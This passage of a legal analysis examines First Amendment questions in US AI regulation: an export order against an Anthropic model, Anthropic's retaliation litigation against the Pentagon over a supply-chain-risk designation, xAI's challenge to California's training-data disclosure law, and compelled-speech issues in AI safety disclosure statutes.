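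That characteristic is partly about text. The government's concern resembles the one behind Rule C if it feared that a foreign spy would read about a flaw and then exploit it, but not if it feared that the model would carry out the attack itself. Commerce never said publicly which it feared, so a judge would have to classify the order without knowing the reason for it.

The procedure would be easier to challenge, even under the lenient rules for park permits, because the letter was secret, took effect immediately and gave Anthropic no published standard to meet. A court might excuse some of that in an emergency, but it would be much less likely to do so if the order lasted a year.

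Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would also have to defend restricting access by nationality. The order cut off Canadian programmers writing software for American lawyers and Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. It did not bar American criminals, who lost access only because Anthropic shut down the service for everyone. The government could answer that its main concern was foreign intelligence services, which can easily work through people in friendly countries. That is a reasonable argument for a brief worldwide pause, but if the control were permanent, a court would want to know why the government could not limit it to particular countries or give Anthropic time to build identity checks.

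### What foreign and American readers could claim

The order treated foreign citizens abroad and those living in the United States alike, although their First Amendment rights differ. The Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside the United States have no rights under the Constitution, so a Canadian programmer in Toronto has no First Amendment claim of her own. A Canadian student in Ohio is in a much better position, because foreigners living in the country do have free-speech rights.

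American users could cite *Lamont*, the foreign-propaganda case, to claim a right to receive the model's answers. The government would respond that it never restricted these users and that Anthropic chose to cut them off. That argument is weak because Anthropic had no practical way to comply while still serving Americans. The argument would be stronger if the government had offered time to check nationality and Anthropic had refused.

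Anthropic could also argue that the order stopped an American company from speaking to people abroad. A federal court in California held in 1986 that the First Amendment protects Americans' communications with foreign audiences as fully as those with audiences at home, unless an overriding interest such as national security justifies a limit. Anthropic would still have to win the disputed argument that Fable 5's answers are partly its own speech.

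Judges would give considerable weight to the government's view of the danger, as they did in *Holder* and *TikTok*. But in *TikTok* the Court deferred to a statute that Congress had passed after years of hearings and negotiation. A confidential agency letter with no public findings gives judges much less to defer to.

### A neutral power used as a punishment

An official can also violate the First Amendment through retaliation, which means using a neutral power against someone because of what that person said. A city may refuse a restaurant a liquor licence for many reasons, but not because the owner criticised the mayor. Retaliation amounts to favouring one viewpoint through enforcement instead of through the text of a law. The rule applies even when the thing withheld is not speech, so Commerce would violate the First Amendment if it refused a developer a licence to ship chips to its foreign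 data centre because the developer's chief executive had criticised the president.

Anthropic has made such a claim against the Pentagon, in a dispute that began before the export order. The military had used Claude since 2024 under terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

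On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide services. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and declared that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March, he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

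Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on March 9. In the California case, no. 26-cv-01996, the government argued that the dispute was about contract terms and trust, not opinions. Officials said Anthropic had wanted the military to call it in real time for permission to exceed its limits, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. A commander could reasonably object to both. The government also argued that nobody can fully inspect a large model, so the military must be able to trust its maker not to hide limits in it. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers called such models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" at a July hearing. The lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly.

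Groups including FIRE, EFF and the Cato Institute filed *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026) in support of Anthropic. They argue that the company's choices about how Claude behaves are expression, so demanding that it remove safeguards compels it to speak. Separately, they argue that the government openly punished Anthropic for its public statements.

The second argument is much stronger. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on military systems. The Pentagon could have had them removed without changing Claude's outputs. A ban on using a model to fire missiles also limits conduct, whatever values lie behind it.

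Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, and she relied on retaliation. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she applied a test with three parts:

1. The plaintiff engaged in protected speech.
2. The government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak.
3. The speech was a substantial motive for the response.

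The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. It is not enough that it could have.

Lin found that Amodei's public arguments about AI in war were protected speech, even though they arose from a contract negotiation. She found direct evidence of motive in the Pentagon's memorandum, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's conduct also undermined its explanation. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same restrictions were in force. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, an under secretary wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

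She accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier and that courts should defer to it on security. But in her view, a permanent ban across all agencies and a bar on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic went far beyond any risk to military systems. She expressly left open Anthropic's separate claim of content and viewpoint discrimination, so her ruling does not decide whether Claude's design or outputs are speech.

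### The conflicting ruling in Washington

The other case concerned a different procurement statute and went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a limited financial loss to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

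On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a risk covered by the statute, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On free speech, it held that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, not from its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

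The two courts disagree about why Hegseth acted, but their results are easier to reconcile. A refusal to buy a product on the seller's terms plausibly explains removing Claude from military systems, but it does not explain well why a housing regulator should be told to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor should be forbidden to use it in unrelated work. An appeals court could uphold the exclusion from military systems and still strike down the broader measures as retaliation.

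Further rulings are likely. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, both sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal against an earlier injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

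### Whether the June order was retaliation

The Pentagon dispute makes it natural to suspect that the export order was also meant to punish Anthropic. EFF raises that possibility, noting that the government restricted Anthropic's models but not others with similar hacking abilities. It also says the order may have been a misguided security measure.

The evidence of a bad motive is much weaker here. The order followed a specific report from outside researchers, and the government lifted it within three weeks, after working with Anthropic on the problem. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Although a request is milder than an order, this one suggests officials were worried about powerful models in general. Lutnick's published statements contain nothing like Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's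 ideology.

Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to "approve" Fable 5 and ensure "alignment across the US Government". The more natural reading of the second phrase is that several agencies had to agree before the model could return, but Fortune (2026) took it to mean alignment with American interests. If officials had demanded changes to the model's opinions, that would raise a serious viewpoint discrimination problem.

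Anthropic is the obvious company to test the question in court, but it did not join Legion's suit and thanked the administration for helping to resolve the matter. Legion's reported claims concern the limits of Commerce's powers, not the department's motive.

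## Disclosure and testing duties

American laws that use a compute threshold contain few bans. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Both laws mainly require them to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. These duties are milder than Rule A, the compute cap, but they raise a free-speech question that the cap does not, because they require a company to say certain things.

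The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent. In 1943 the Supreme Court stopped West Virginia from making schoolchildren salute the flag, and in 1977 it protected a New Hampshire driver who had covered the motto "Live Free or Die" on his licence plates. The right also covers refusing to state facts. North Carolina made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of earlier donations had reached the charities. In 1988 the Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down the requirement, but it said the state could collect the same figures and publish them itself.

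Governments also make companies label food, file accounts and report chemical spills. Many of those duties might fail strict scrutiny, so courts have developed less demanding tests for business disclosures.

### The three standards

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards for laws that compel disclosure:

| Standard | When it applies | What the government must show |
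|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | A compelling interest and the least restrictive means |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | A reasonable link to the government's interest, and no unjustified or undue burden |

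Commercial speech is, at its core, speech that proposes a sale. *Central Hudson* (1980) concerned a New York ban on advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that.

Some judges apply *Zauderer* to almost any factual disclosure about a product, while others would limit it to correcting misleading advertisements. The narrow reading would make AI transparency laws harder to defend, because a developer that says nothing about its training data has not misled anyone.

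*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the lenient *Zauderer* standard harder to use. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice about state programmes that included abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

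The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, first read that limit narrowly. In 2019 it upheld a local warning about mobile-phone radiation because the warning did not force shops to take sides in a heated political controversy. Later panels decided that scientific disagreement could also make a warning controversial, and blocked cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and the food chemical acrylamide. Researchers also disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so those rulings suggest that courts could block mandatory statements about that risk too.

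In two 2024 decisions, the Ninth Circuit went further and applied strict scrutiny to reporting requirements. One law required social media companies to tell the state whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The other, a children's design code, required online businesses to assess whether their services might harm children. The court objected that the code "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), the court narrowed an injunction against the code in March 2026, but the changes concerned other provisions, such as age estimation.

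The Ninth Circuit explained both decisions in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), which upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report the reasons for large price rises. Judge Lucy Koh wrote that the two California laws had forced companies to give subjective opinions on political questions, while Oregon's law required economic information about a product. She also thought that laws requiring reports to a government agency should not face strict scrutiny by default, but the panel did not have to decide that because Oregon's law passed intermediate scrutiny.

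The drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. On June 22, 2026, the Court invited the federal government's views, which it does in about a dozen cases a term (Morgan, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, 2026). xAI filed a brief supporting the companies. The companies ask whether intermediate scrutiny is enough for a reporting duty that aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a product (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O’Day*, 2026). A ruling could therefore change the standard for AI laws even if it doesn't mention AI.

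### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, has no compute threshold. It applies to anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since the start of 2022, with exceptions for certain security, aviation and defence systems. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its website, covering twelve topics. These include:

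- who owns the datasets or where they came from, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how large they are, in general ranges, and what types of data they contain
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information
- how the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
- when the data was collected and first used
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

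xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and posted a brief summary the next day. It argued that a fuller one would take its trade secrets without compensation, that the law compelled speech, and that the law was too vague. In its motion for an injunction it called AB 2013 a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime", Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports.

Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court for central California, refused to suspend the law on March 4, 2026. He did accept that xAI could sue, because it had disclosed only part of what the law might require and the state would not rule out enforcement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his free-speech reasoning, which had four steps:

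1. AB 2013 makes a company speak directly to the public, so strict scrutiny applies unless the speech is commercial.
2. The speech is probably commercial, because the summaries help people choose between models on the market.
3. *Central Hudson* fits better than *Zauderer*. The judge was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.
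4. Consumers could plausibly use the information, but the evidence did not yet show whether the state had demanded more than it needed.

xAI also argued that California wanted to influence its models' opinions by exposing supposedly biased data. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute regulated outputs. A customer might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data, he wrote, and there is nothing political about that.

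In his fourth step, the judge found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but the company needed to show that it was likely to win to get an injunction. Its other claims failed at this stage largely because they lacked detail. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) notes that xAI never alleged that its datasets or cleaning methods were unusual.

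California's consumer argument is stronger for some topics than for others. A hospital choosing a model could clearly use a description of the data, but it is harder to see what a customer would do with the date a developer first used a dataset. Some of the most interested readers are not customers. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on her drawings. Her interest is legitimate, but it does not concern a purchase, and the judge called the speech commercial because it informs purchases.

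On appeal, xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California wants something close to rational-basis review, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A coalition including the privacy group S.T.O.P. compares the summaries to an ingredient label and would apply *Zauderer*. At least one free-speech group, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, supports the state. It argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

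xAI argued its appeal on November 18, 2026, and the Ninth Circuit had not ruled as of November 28, Popular AI reports. The judges could avoid the larger question by holding that xAI simply offered too little evidence for an injunction. Even a broad ruling would bind only courts in the western states. Judges reviewing the New York and Illinois laws could decline to follow it, so Transformer's headline overstates the immediate danger.

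### Facts, opinions and conduct in the safety laws

SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 each combine several duties, and a court could uphold some and strike down others.

| Duty | What the developer must supply | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a new model | Plain facts | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson*, and probably valid |
| Reporting a safety incident | Mostly facts, sent to the government | Lenient review, and probably valid |
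| Publishing a safety framework | Company policy mixed with opinion about risk | Disputed |
| Summarising a risk assessment | Test results mixed with opinion about risk | Disputed, with strict scrutiny possible |
| Following the framework, testing or undergoing an audit | Conduct | Rational-basis review for the conduct itself |

Duties to disclose facts are the safest from First Amendment challenge. A RAISE Act transparency report must list a model's release date, languages and types of output, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* (2026). SB 53 requires similar details. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in the Oregon case because he thought the demand for pricing reasons was unconstitutional, but even he accepted that the state could require disclosure of a drug's price, sales revenue and time on the market.

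AI incident reports resemble reports of chemical spills. California generally gives companies 15 days to file them and New York gives 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A company must judge whether an event is serious enough to report, but that judgement is much narrower than those required to write an essay on the dangers of AI.

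The framework requirement is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. California's *SB 53* requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a framework that explains how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. If the company already has such a policy, publishing it discloses a fact about the company. In the social media case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could require platforms to disclose their existing moderation policies. But SB 53 also applies to a company that has no such policy, perhaps because its founders think an AI catastrophe is unrealistic. That company would have to write about a danger it does not believe in and cover topics the legislature chose.

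California has a good answer. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by physical results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Asking a developer about those risks is very different from asking a platform what counts as racism. The developer also sets its own thresholds and may conclude that its models fall well below them.

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk weakens this answer. The law protects a mistaken statement only if it was reasonable and the developer made it in good faith, so the attorney general could pursue a company whose low estimate of risk was sincere but, in the state's view, unreasonable. Punishing a company for a disputed forecast would look like punishing it for an opinion. The ban is much easier to defend if the state uses it only against false statements of fact, such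 as a claim to have run tests that never took place.

ZwillGen (2025) notes that large developers in California must also send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. The fundraising case suggests that requiring reports to an agency is less intrusive than requiring speech to the public. But the reports under the children's code were confidential too, and the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny because they required opinions.

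Under the First Amendment, duties to act differ from duties to speak. A state can require a developer to test whether its model will break into a copy of a network, much as it can require a factory to test its boilers. If the state made release depend on the result, the rule would also have to be judged under the law on prior restraints. The final RAISE Act dropped a proposed requirement for outside audits, but Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. Opening records to an auditor is conduct, and public companies already do it for their accounts.

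Publishing test or audit results is speech. Under the First Amendment, requiring a company to publish a fact, such as "The model completed 14 of 40 intrusion tasks," is safer than requiring it to publish an opinion, such as "The remaining risk is acceptable," even if both appear in the same document. Similarly, an audit that checks whether a company kept its own promises is safer than one that requires the company to endorse the auditor's view of the danger.

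### Why a size threshold does not solve the problem

A neutral threshold does not make the whole statute content-neutral, because the threshold determines only who must speak, while the compelled-speech question concerns what they must say. If a city required only shops larger than 1,000 square metres to display a notice about abortion, the notice would still be content-based, even though floor area is a neutral criterion. For the same reason, SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations cannot justify what the developer must write.

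The threshold affects whether the duty is too burdensome. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test of more than $500 million a year. A company that size can easily afford to write a safety report. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, and under strict scrutiny a challenger could point to a developer with $400 million in revenue and an equally capable model. The compute threshold that still defines a frontier model fits the safety aim better, as long as capability rises with compute.

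### The case against disclosure laws

In *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), FIRE objects that labels and disclaimers turn developers and users into "government mouthpieces", and that broad AI bills combine compelled disclosures with interference in how developers design expressive systems. It would rely instead on existing laws against fraud, defamation and other harms. Its argument is strongest against a warning that a chatbot must insert into every conversation, because the warning changes the message itself. The argument is weaker against a requirement to publish a framework on a company's website, which doesn't interrupt any conversation. Relying on fraud law also does little to inform the public about a dangerous model before someone is hurt.

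Morgan, a lawyer at the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation, argues more broadly that legislators like disclosure because companies bear the cost, and that Oregon's law forces firms to reveal their strategy to competitors. He endorses xAI's warning that, if the law stands, a state could demand any information it thinks consumers might find interesting. That warning goes too far, because Bernal noted that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest. The concern about secrets is more serious, but SB 53 addresses much of it by letting developers redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redaction (California *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

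Sokhansanj and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI think transparency laws can survive a First Amendment challenge if legislators draft them carefully. They advise lawmakers to require facts rather than judgements, to tie the facts to a product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A safety law drafted this way would require a developer to disclose the name of each test, the version of the model, the score and any safeguards in place during the test, but would leave the developer free to say what it thinks the score means.

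Under this approach, a company could publish a table of scores that few readers understand and omit its own staff's view that the model is dangerous, which may be what the public most needs to know. A legislature could require companies to disclose such views under a separate provision, and state that the rest of the statute survives if a court strikes that provision down.
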